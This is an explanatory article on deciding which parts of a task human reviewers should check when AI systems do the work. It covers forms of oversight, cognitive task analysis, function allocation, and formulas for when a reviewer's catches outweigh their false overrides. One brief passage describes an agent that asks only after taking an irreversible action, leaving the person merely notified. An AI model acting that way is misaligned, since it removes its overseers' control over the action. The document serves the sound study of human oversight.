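# Which parts of a task benefit from human oversight of AI, and which do not

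## What does it mean for a person to oversee part of a task?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Radiologists do this when they review a program's reading of a brain scan, and software developers do it when they read code that an AI system has written. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They divide it into monitoring how the system works and what it produces, and intervening by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the matter to someone else. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a fault and enough power to act on it. The basic unit of oversight is a human check, in which a person reviews an AI output or action and can change or stop it.

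Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, now require such checks, usually described as having "a human in the loop". The phrase doesn't specify what the person checks, when, or with what power. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that policymakers who put a person into an automated decision rarely say what they want that person to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and preserving someone's job. Even correcting errors covers several different activities. If a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment gets its sums wrong, a doctor can catch the mistake by going over the numbers. But a doctor who only goes over the numbers will miss that the program assumed a blood transfusion was available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one.

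A system can perform badly even when a person reviews its decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system that accused people of fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong. Even when a person had reviewed the case, 44% of the accusations were wrong, which is still far too many. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the difference in error rates is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added.

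The person's power also varies a great deal. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate three arrangements and illustrate them with a route planner for a car:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the program presents one route and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In an *endpoint action*, the program presents several routes (the fastest, the most fuel-efficient) and the driver picks one.
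- In an *involved interaction*, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and the program asks a series of questions about timing, luggage and passengers. It may end up recommending the train.

They count a person as having real influence if different answers from that person could lead the machine to different outputs. Being able to stop the machine does not count. They favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice problems, though they concede that it makes the process harder to predict. Their argument is about how much influence a person can have. It does not establish that this influence improves the answers, which experiments would have to test.

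A useful description of oversight therefore has to be more specific. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of work on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out actions with software tools), gave full credit only when it was clear when the person stepped in and for which kind of action. A general statement that a human was in the loop earned partial credit.

### Three ways to cut a task into components

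A component is a part of a task that a person can check separately. There are at least three ways to find components, and a task usually allows all of them.

The first way to divide a task is by step. Suppose an AI tool helps with a household's tax return. It reads the receipts, works out which expenses are deductible, decides what to claim and files the form. The householder could check only that the tool read the receipts correctly, or only review the claim before the tool files it.

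Another way is to divide the task by case, so that a person reviews only some cases even though the steps are the same in all of them. A bank's software can approve the weekly supermarket payment by itself but hold a large first payment to a foreign account until a clerk has looked at it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this division for AI agents, with an automated policy handling low-risk, reversible actions and people reviewing those that are novel, irreversible, high-impact or low-confidence.

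Dividing a task by case has the weakness that reviewers never see errors in the cases the system treats as routine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two arrangements for the main US food-benefit programme. In the first, people reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged. In the second, they also continued ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target under the first arrangement and 25 under the second. When it flagged all of them, the counts were 21 and 27. These figures depend on assumed rates, but as one would expect, reviewing unflagged cases matters more when the AI is worse at picking out doubtful ones.

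Oversight can also be divided by the qualities of the result that a person checks. If an AI system drafts a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, a person can check whether the dates and the rent are correct, whether the lease supports the demand, whether the tone is right for someone the tenant has to keep dealing with, and whether anything in the letter, such as a threat or a private detail, could do harm. These are checks of facts, reasoning, tone and safety, and one person may be good at some and poor at others.

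AI systems can also do well on one quality of a task and worse on another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged separately whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given evidence for it. The top-rated human reviewers scored 92.3% on correctness. Three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, but they raised more significant issues. An editor with limited time to check an AI review would probably do best to start with whether its criticisms are correct.

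A single score for the whole task hides this unevenness. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied debt cases in which a court can rule against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. Reviewers have to judge several requirements, and the researchers measured errors on each one. With an AI assistant, people made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off, 47% fewer on the last payment date and the legal time limit, and 48% fewer on the debtor's address. Average accuracy rose by only 5.3 percentage points. In this study the AI was helping the person, but the same measurement works for human checks on AI.

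The legal requirements were already written as a list, but most skilled work has no such list. Researchers create one through interviews and observation, a method called cognitive task analysis.

### The four-stage model

The best-known way of cutting a task by step comes from research on automation in general, well before modern AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted a principled basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four:

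1. *Information acquisition*: sensing and collecting data.
2. *Information analysis*: combining the data, estimating and predicting.
3. *Decision*: choosing among possible actions.
4. *Action*: carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. A scanner collects the images. The AI system highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, so analysis is highly automated. A radiologist makes the diagnosis and other staff treat the patient, so decision and action remain mostly human. Another hospital could keep the same analysis and automate more of the decision, for instance by letting the system sort patients into urgent and non-urgent queues by itself. Both hospitals would have "AI with human oversight", but the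 overseers would have quite different jobs.

It matters which stages a person checks, because a wrong final answer can start at any of them. The scan may have missed part of the brain, or the software may have misread a clear image. The probability may be right, but the threshold for calling a doctor may be too high. Even a highly skilled radiologist who sees only a probability score has little chance of noticing the first two faults.

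*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, describes a dispute about this way of thinking, specifically about scales that rank how much of a task a machine does. Critics object that such scales fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the degree of automation can change from moment to moment, and that "semi-autonomous" has no definite meaning without some such scale. The critics have a point about interchangeability, and Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar one when they noted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A person who no longer gathers the information may understand it less well when they have to make a decision. According to the review, people lose the most awareness of what is happening when an AI system handles a whole function, from collecting data through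 to acting. The four stages are therefore useful for showing where checks could go, but automating one stage can make it harder for a person to check the next.

### Forms of oversight

Once it is clear which component a person is to check, there is still the question of when. There are five common forms.

| Form | What the person sees | What the person can easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | A slip in carrying out a sound plan |
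| Approving an action | One proposed action, before it happens | A problem that only shows across many actions |
| Checking a result | The finished output | Damage done along the way |
| Deciding cases the AI passes on | Cases the AI treats as risky or doubtful | Errors the AI makes with confidence |
| Auditing samples afterwards | A selection of past work | Errors outside the sample |

The forms of oversight differ in workload and in what they reveal. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. Showing that person every command may not be better, since the one that matters may be among hundreds. They also note that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control over the action.

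Software companies have looked for a middle ground between having users approve every action and having them approve very few. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that can pause either for the user to confirm a proposed action or to return control to the user, who can then change the details or add missing context. The same document reports signs that approving individual actions is becoming hard to sustain, and cites Microsoft's position that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. This would replace the second form in the table with the fourth, which depends on how well the system recognises when it is uncertain.

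In practice, people combine several kinds of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about the coding agents they used. The developers set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large company, so the findings describe some early heavy users, not developers in general.

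Auditing, unlike the other forms of oversight, mostly protects future cases. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report helps the patient it describes. A designer who reviews several months of reports may find that the system has steadily worsened and retrain it, but this doesn't help the patients already seen. Gaube and colleagues call the first real-time oversight and the second systemic oversight, and they think high-risk uses often need both.

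### What a check can do to an answer

A person checking an AI's output can correct an error or change a right answer to a wrong one. Discussions of oversight tend to focus on the first. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes how people who trust a system too much let its errors through, while those who trust it too little or are overconfident override accurate outputs.

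Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If a proofreader fixes six of the ten spelling mistakes in an AI-written article, the catch rate is 60%. If the proofreader also misspells some words that the AI had spelled correctly, those changes count towards the false override rate.

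To catch an error, a person has to notice it and know how to correct it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether education experts could tell when an AI system had misjudged a teaching video. The researchers planted errors among the system's ratings, and the experts flagged 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. The 44% is best read as an upper limit on the catch rate, because an expert who senses that a rating is wrong may still not know the right one. Experts flagged 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a catch rate measured on glaring mistakes will overstate how often people catch subtle ones.

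A reviewer can catch many errors just by objecting often. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows this with AI reviewers in place of human ones. A model reviewing its own answers detected a larger share of errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different family of models detected fewer errors but improved accuracy significantly. The self-reviewing model did little damage only because the model that revised the answers mostly ignored it. Of the 18 correct answers it rejected, 15 came back unchanged and 3 became wrong. The false override rate, measured over all correct answers, was therefore about 6%. If the revising model had acted on every rejection, accuracy would have been lower than with no review at all. When a human reviewer has the final say,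 there is no later step at which a mistaken rejection can be ignored.

*Noise* is variation in human judgement that is unrelated to whether the AI is right. An editor may pass a sentence on Monday and strike it out on Thursday, or two editors may disagree about it for no reason that either can give. Noise is different from strictness. In Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring, the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and steps in when the evidence seems strong enough. A strict reviewer steps in on weaker evidence, and so will usually catch more errors but also spoil more right answers. A noisy reviewer steps in partly at random, and telling that reviewer to be stricter or more lenient does not help, because the decisions are only loosely connected to the AI's mistakes. If the AI is usually right, most of these random changes will fall on correct answers, and the overall harm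 depends on how accurate the AI was to begin with.

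## How does cognitive task analysis break a task into parts?

The written procedure for a skilled job usually lists the actions and leaves out the judgements that make the job difficult. A museum's procedure may include checking each record against the specimen's label but leave out how an experienced curator spots a date that cannot be right. Someone deciding where a person should check an AI system needs to know about those judgements, and cognitive task analysis helps to identify them.

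Most methods of cognitive task analysis are older than modern AI, and some began as ways to design training. Research on *function allocation*, which means deciding which parts of a job to give to machines and which to leave to people, is even older.

### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that listed eleven comparisons between people and machines. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and with force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

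The obvious way to use the list is to assign each function to whichever side does it better. According to a 1997 review cited by De Winter and Dodou (2011) in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, practitioners still used the list or a variant of it more than any other technique. Parts of it are out of date. For instance, the report assigned reasoning from examples to humans, but machine learning does exactly this. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do, and in 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

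In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that automation changes the human work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Updating the list would not answer this objection. Suppose a hospital has an AI system draft its discharge letters. A doctor who wrote the letter had to go through the patient's notes, but a doctor who approves a draft can skip them, and may then fail to notice that the draft leaves out an allergy. Checking the draft is a new job, so nobody had compared people and machines at it beforehand.

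Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of industrial plants typically automated normal operation and left abnormal conditions to the operator. This division could add to the operator's problems instead of removing them.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They point out that the 1951 report already urged caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also warned that pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose some of their manual skill. De Winter and Dodou mainly object that an engineer has to decide whether to automate a particular function, and the critics' calls for people and machines to work as a team do not settle that decision.

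That seems fair, but the list compares a person working alone with a machine working alone, which is the wrong comparison for human checks. A designer needs to know how the AI alone compares with the AI plus a person checking it. A person can be worse than the AI at a job and still catch some of its mistakes, or be better at the job and catch very few.

### Goals, subgoals and plans

Hierarchical task analysis is more useful to a designer than a general list because it starts from one particular task. Annett and colleagues developed it in the 1960s, originally to train people who controlled processes in steel and petrochemical plants. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) explains that the analyst begins with goals, not actions. A bare list of actions can mislead because people reach the same goal in different ways on different occasions.

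The analyst splits the main goal into subgoals and splits those again as far as is useful. Each resulting unit, or *operation*, has a goal, a condition that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been met. A *plan* then states how the operations fit together. It may be a fixed sequence, a rule for choosing between operations, or an instruction to do two things at once. The household tax return from the previous section might come out like this:

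- **Goal:** file a correct tax return
  - 1. Collect the receipts
  - 2. Read the date and amount on each one
  - 3. Decide what is deductible
    - 3.1 Identify the type of expense
    - 3.2 Separate business use from private use
    - 3.3 Apply the tax rule for that type
  - 4. Fill in the form and file it
- **Plan:** do 1 to 4 in order. At 3.2, ask the householder about any purchase that could be either.

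The plan already contains a human check, and it states what sets the check off.

The splitting could go on indefinitely, so Annett gives a rule for when to stop. The analyst multiplies the probability that an operation fails by the cost of the failure, and stops when the product is acceptably small. Suppose the AI tool misreads one receipt in a hundred and each misreading costs £5 to put right. The expected cost is 5p per receipt, so there is little reason to analyse step 2 further. If the tool wrongly splits the phone bill between business and private use one time in ten, and each mistake costs £200, the expected cost is £20 per bill, so step 3.2 is worth analysing further. In practice the analyst often has to estimate both numbers.

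A second piece of arithmetic, which Annett takes from earlier work by Alphonse Chapanis, shows why it pays to find the worst step. If the errors from different steps are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

total variance = variance of step 1 + variance of step 2 + …

Variance is the square of the typical error, so large errors account for a disproportionate share of the total. If one step typically throws the final tax bill out by £30 and another by £10, their variances are 900 and 100. Halving the first error removes 675 of the total of 1,000, whereas eliminating the second removes only 100. Adding the variances assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, which is doubtful when one AI system does every step. For example, a misread receipt in step 2 can cause a wrong deduction in step 3.

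Both calculations show which operations would benefit most from a successful check, but not whether a person would notice the failure. To judge whether a check is likely to succeed, the analyst has to know what the person would be looking for.

### Bringing out the judgements

By the 1990s researchers had several ways of studying expert judgement, but these took a lot of time and training. For the US Navy, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, developed a lighter version for people who design training courses. Militello and Hutton published it more widely in 1998. It consists of three interviews and a table. Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, give the steps and timings:

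1. **Task diagram (30 to 60 minutes).** The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and marks those that take judgement or problem-solving. The limit keeps the interview from sinking into detail too early.
2. **Knowledge audit (one to two hours).** For each difficult step, the interviewer asks for real examples of expertise, such as noticing that something expected has not happened, or departing from a procedure that wasn't going to work. For each example the interviewer also asks why a novice would find it hard, and what cues and strategies the expert used.
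3. **Simulation interview (one to two hours).** The expert works through a realistic scenario. At each important point the interviewer asks what is going on, what the expert would do, which information led to that view, what else might explain it, and what mistakes an inexperienced person would make.
4. **Cognitive demands table.** The analyst brings the answers together, listing the difficult judgements, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use.

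One optional question in the knowledge audit already covers a situation close to AI oversight. The interviewer asks about times when the equipment was misleading and the expert had to rely on experience to avoid being fooled.

The cues are probably the most useful part of the table for someone designing a check. If a curator can tell that a date is wrong because the collector had died by then, a reviewer needs to see the collector's name next to the date to catch the same error.

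Militello and colleagues tested the methods with graduate students, who used them to interview experts and then wrote training materials. The students consistently brought out knowledge based on experience, and their materials were accurate and important for training. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, the 1998 article, also describes the methods as easy to use. These results are good evidence that beginners can use the interviews to prepare training, but they don't show how to divide work between people and machines. The 1997 report leaves the design of systems to future research.

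The *critical decision method*, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published in 1989, examines fewer events in more depth. The expert picks a real incident that tested their skill and recounts it. The interviewer builds a timeline with the expert, marks the points where a decision changed the course of events, and goes back over each one to ask what the expert noticed, expected and considered doing. The interviewer also asks what would have happened if some detail had been different. Using a real incident keeps the expert from describing how the job is supposed to go, although their memory of it may be selective.

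Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues used this method with six defence intelligence analysts in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*. Each analyst described a memorable piece of work, and the researchers traced how expertise developed and where the analysts drew on it. Reading routine reports mattered at almost every later stage. It gave the analysts a sense of what was normal, which helped them notice unusual events, judge what a customer would find interesting and see what information was missing.

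Hepenstal and colleagues warn that if analysts saved time by having software extract names and places from the reports, and stopped reading the reports themselves, they would gradually lose background knowledge that they need for the rest of the job, including for questioning the software. This is an example of the change that Dekker and Woods described. The warning is a prediction based on six interviews, and the researchers did not follow analysts before and after such a change.

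### Who needs to see, predict and direct whom?

The interviews described so far concentrate on one person's judgement, whereas *cognitive work analysis* starts from the whole system in which people work. The analyst describes the system at several levels, from its purpose and values, through the functions that serve them, down to physical equipment. For road maintenance, the purpose might be to keep roads safe and open, and one value might be to disrupt traffic as little as possible. Inspection and scheduling would be functions, and the lorries and signs would be equipment.

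*Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (Baber, Salmon and Waterson, 2026) applies this to a team of people and an AI agent scheduling highway maintenance. It concludes that the AI belongs at the level of functions, not at the bottom with the tools, and that through those functions it influences the values the system serves. Somebody then has to take on new work. Traffic managers might have to cover maintenance scheduling as well, or highway engineers might need a new role confirming the AI's schedule. Either change could require more coordination with everyone else involved. A plan that only added "human approval" after the AI's schedule would leave out most of this work.

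*Interdependence analysis* comes closer to showing how to design an individual check. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed it for people working with robots. For each subtask, the analyst notes who could do it and who could help, then works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other's work.

For the tax tool, the householder has to be able to see which receipt and which rule led to a deduction, predict whether the tool will ask or guess when a purchase is ambiguous, and change the tool's decision before it files the form. The tool also depends on the householder for facts it can't get otherwise, such as a child's use of the laptop for homework, so the householder needs a way to enter them. A householder who sees only the final total and an "approve" button has formal control over the return but can't check the deductions.

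Giving the householder all of this takes time, and a long list of receipts and rules may be hard to check. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, *Function Allocation Considerations in the Era of Human Autonomy Teaming*, approaches allocation by exploring such trade-offs between alternative arrangements.

### Turning interviews into a score

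These methods produce diagrams and tables, but a designer still has to decide what to automate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to make that decision easier in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. They sought a way to choose between three arrangements. In *automation*, the AI does the whole task. In *augmentation*, it gives information or advice and a person decides. In *collaboration*, the person and the AI go back and forth, building on each other's work.

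The researchers studied three kinds of scientific work. They interviewed four experts on protein crystallisation, in which scientists try out conditions until a protein forms crystals that they can examine with X-rays. They also interviewed twelve experts on genome annotation, which means finding genes in a DNA sequence and working out what they do. To study how biological collections are digitised, they interviewed eight curators as a group and observed the work. The individual interviews used a variant of applied cognitive task analysis, with follow-up questions based on the critical decision method.

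Each kind of work had three steps, which gave nine tasks to score. The researchers rated each task on 18 criteria. Eight concerned the task itself, such as how much it varies and whether it relies on knowledge that is hard to write down. Six concerned risks and effects on workers, and four concerned reasons for wanting AI, such as a need to work faster or at a larger scale. An answer scored 0 points if it favoured automation, 2 if it favoured keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favoured collaboration. Most criteria had a weight of 1, but social or ethical reasons and enjoyment of the work had a weight of 2, and workload and high stakes had a weight of 3.

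| Work | Step | Score | Suggested arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein crystallisation | Choose the first conditions | 30 | Augmentation |
| Protein crystallisation | Judge whether good crystals have formed | 24 | Augmentation |
| Protein crystallisation | Choose follow-up conditions | 35 | Collaboration |
| Genome annotation | Find the genes | 35 | Collaboration |
| Genome annotation | Work out their function | 35 | Collaboration |
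| Genome annotation | Check data quality | 30 | Augmentation |
| Biological collections | Photograph specimens and labels | 16 | Automation |
| Biological collections | Transcribe the labels | 25 | Augmentation |
| Biological collections | Check the quality of the transcribed data | 29 | Augmentation |

The collections work is the clearest example of how the scoring separates the steps of one job. Irons and colleagues say that transcription and quality control need a person largely because they are cognitively more complex than photography. Their individual ratings only partly support this, because they rated both tasks lower than photography on the complexity of coordination.

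Transcription scored higher than photography partly because the labels vary more. The raters also judged that people need to know what happens during transcription for later work, and that the people who transcribe find it meaningful. Quality control also varies more than photography and is more exposed to changing circumstances, and it alone relies on knowledge that is hard to write down. The raters considered all three steps high-stakes, so stakes don't explain the difference in scores.

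These are different reasons for keeping a person. If quality control relies on knowledge that nobody has written down, a curator may well catch errors that the software misses. Citizen scientists often do the transcription. If they enjoy it, that may be a good reason to let them continue, but it doesn't show that they read faded handwriting better than an AI system. Combining both kinds of reason into one score hides which of them relates to accuracy.

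### How far can the scores be trusted?

Two researchers scored each of the nine tasks on 18 criteria, using the same interview material. They gave opposite answers, such as yes and no or low and high, on about 20% of the scores (roughly 30), and settled these by discussion. On another 15%, one researcher chose medium and the other chose low or high, and they used the average.

Disagreements like these can change the recommendation. Under the published rules, changing the answer on high stakes from no to yes adds six points, and only five points separate the highest augmentation scores from the collaboration scores. The weights were also a matter of judgement, and the team adjusted them after a trial on one task. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria should override the rest. For example, an ethical reason for a person to decide should still apply even if the total on everything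 else is low.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers never compared the scores with the measured accuracy of people or AI. They left out what AI systems can currently do so that a team could use the criteria early in a project. A score of 16 for photography therefore means that the task resembles others that earlier research found suitable for automation, but it does not show that an automated camera would do the job well. Irons and colleagues suggest that the criteria may be most useful as a list of things to look into, which seems right.

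Experts leave things out in interviews because much of a practised skill no longer takes conscious attention, which makes it hard to describe. Johnson (2025) writes in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that experts who teach without cognitive task analysis can omit 40 to 70% of the key steps or cues. The paper gives no source for that range, so the estimate is not reliable. Omissions are still serious, because a designer cannot assign a check to a step that nobody has mentioned.

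Dominguez and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three or four experts. Annett recommends combining interviews with direct observation, manuals, performance records and accident data. The other sources matter because experts with the same training may all leave out the same thing.

Cognitive task analysis also concentrates on what people find difficult. Irons and colleagues note that it may overlook easier steps that would be good candidates for automation. This is a problem for oversight too, because an AI system may fail at something that experts find too easy to mention. No curator would describe copying a catalogue number as a difficult judgement, but a language model might fill in a plausible number where the label is torn. To find errors like that, the analyst has to look at the AI's output as well as interview the experts.

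### Applying the methods to newer AI

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) build Dekker and Woods's objection into the procedure in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*. They start with a task analysis and list possible AI functions for each subtask. They then describe the job each function would leave for the person and rate that job low, medium or high on two criteria: whether people still regularly use the knowledge it requires, and whether they still learn from doing it. If the job rates poorly, the team changes the AI functions and tries again. They design the screens only after this process.

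They illustrate this with an invented company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. In one version, an AI system analyses data from the building and past projects and writes the technical requirements, which an engineer then reviews. This does badly on knowledge, because the engineer no longer works with the data and may not understand the project well enough to tell whether the requirements are right. The engineer also doesn't learn what they need for the next subtask, designing the system. For the design, Zinsli and colleagues prefer to have the engineer propose options and the AI give evidence for and against each.

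The final design provides no AI support for analyzing project data. This protects the engineer's knowledge, but the company wanted AI partly because it had too many old quotations for anyone to use. We can't tell whether it would lose more from slow quotations or from badly checked requirements, because the company is invented and there are no real figures to compare.

Human review can be worthwhile even when it catches only some errors, provided the reviewer changes few correct answers to wrong ones. Zinsli and colleagues argue that people are not suited to supervising AI at all, because the errors of a better system are harder to spot. This difficulty is real, and the experts in the *EduPanel* test missed more than half of the planted errors, but it doesn't justify such a general conclusion.

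A task analysis can't settle such questions, so its results are best treated as hypotheses about where a person is needed. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Fitts and his co-authors already saw that comparing people with machines would require a research programme to collect data on human performance. The CSIRO result for quality control, for example, suggests that curators will correct more of an AI system's transcription errors than they introduce. That could be false even if the analysis of their expertise is right, because a curator who knows what a wrong date looks like may still miss one after checking several hundred records in an afternoon.

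## When does a human check raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Whether a curator's review makes an AI system's transcriptions more accurate depends on three numbers: the AI's accuracy (p), the curator's catch rate (d) and the curator's false override rate (f). The AI gets a share 1 − p of the labels wrong and a share p right, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)d − pf

The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct answers affects 1,000 items as the AI gets better.

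| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80 | 24 | +5.6 points |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | +1.3 points |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | −0.85 points |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | −2.6 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. At 95% the check does harm because there are 19 correct answers to spoil for every error to catch, and this reviewer is only about 13 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The break-even point is where the two effects cancel:

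break-even accuracy = d ÷ (d + f) = 0.40 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.93

The same person can therefore raise accuracy on one component and lower it on another. Suppose the tax tool from earlier decides correctly whether an expense is deductible 80% of the time and reads the amount on a receipt correctly 95% of the time. If the two tasks are equally common and the householder's two rates are the same for both, checking everything raises overall accuracy by about 2.4 points. Checking only the deductions raises it by 2.8 points and takes less time.

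A low false override rate matters more as the AI becomes more accurate. To raise accuracy, a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% must wrongly change fewer than 2.1% of correct answers when the AI is 95% accurate, and fewer than 0.4% when it is 99% accurate. Some reviewers do much worse. If the education experts in the *EduPanel* test had changed every rating they flagged and corrected every flagged error, their catch rate of 44% and false override rate of 10% would have meant a break-even AI accuracy of about 81%.

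The table simplifies by holding the two rates fixed. A better AI system has usually stopped making the easy errors, so the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Reviewers who know it is better may also override it less. Both rates need measuring again when the system changes.

### Where the two rates come from

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on ability and partly on how they treat the AI's answer. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) models people who make judgements with and without AI advice. Its appendix derives the condition under which the AI does better alone than with a person deciding. This condition is the break-even rule above, with the two rates broken down further.

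Let h be how often the person is right when working alone. To catch an error, the person has to be someone who would have got the item right, and has to ignore the AI's wrong advice. To spoil a correct answer, they have to be someone who would have got it wrong, and ignore the AI's right advice:

- d = h × the share of wrong advice they ignore
- f = (1 − h) × the share of right advice they ignore

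Suppose a person is right 70% of the time without AI advice, and ignores half of the AI's wrong advice and a fifth of its right advice. The catch rate is 35%, the false override rate is 6%, and the break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 85%. This person would raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time, even though the person is less accurate than the AI.

That works only because the person ignores wrong advice more often than right advice. If they ignored both equally often, the break-even point would be h, and the combined accuracy would fall between the person's and the AI's. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad can therefore raise accuracy above the AI's only by being more accurate than the AI overall.

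The breakdown assumes that, within one kind of item, the person is no more likely to make a mistake on items the AI gets wrong than on items it gets right. This assumption is often false, and it matters a lot.

### Opportunity and risk

To see how much a person could add, it helps to have the person and the AI answer the same items separately. *Opportunity* is the share of all items on which the person is right and the AI is wrong. *Risk* is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI is right. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give an example with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and 5 of the errors are on the same cases. That is enough to fill in the whole table:

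| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person right** | 2 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 10 | 5 |

Opportunity is 8 out of 25, or 32%, and risk is 10 out of 25, or 40%. If the person's answer always replaced the AI's, the 8 would become right and the 10 would become wrong. The other cases would stay as they were. So:

change from always using the person's answer = opportunity − risk

Here that is a loss of two cases, or 8 percentage points.

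Now imagine someone who always knew which of the two answers to use. They would get 20 cases right, missing only the 5 that defeat both. The AI alone gets 12 right, so perfect selection adds 8, which is the opportunity. If the person had been the more accurate of the two, perfect selection would have added the cases where the AI was right and the person wrong, which is the risk. The more accurate source always has the smaller number of cases that the other could rescue, so:

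gain from perfect selection over the better source = the smaller of opportunity and risk

Each error that the AI and the person share reduces this possible gain by one item. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 85% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1.5% of items, leaving 8.5% where the person could correct the AI. If the person was also wrong on half of the items the AI got wrong, that share would be 5%. If the person was wrong on all of them, it would be zero, and no method of choosing between their answers could improve on the AI. The person is 85% accurate in all three cases, so a reviewer's accuracy alone doesn't show how much they can add. For a new AI system, somebody has to measure how much the errors overlap.

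Hemmer and colleagues argue that a person and an AI may make different errors because they have different information or because they process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, an AI model estimated house prices from a table of data, while people could also see a photograph of the house. In another, people classified images with help from two AI models, one of which differed from them in capability more than the other. Both kinds of difference increased the potential gain from working together, and in both experiments the team outperformed the person and the AI working alone. When designing a check, it is probably easier to give the reviewer different information than to find one who processes it differently, but a reviewer who sees only what the AI saw has to rely on reasoning differently about it.

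*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which 1,621 people judged sentiment in text or solved logical reasoning problems. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI recommendation with an explanation but could not discuss it with the AI. Those with advice realised only 21 to 38% of the gain that perfect selection would have given. On every item that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI. The wrong recommendation evidently pulled some of them away from answers they would have got right. Comparing answers that people and the AI gave separately will therefore tend to overstate how many of the AI's errors people correct once they have seen its answer.

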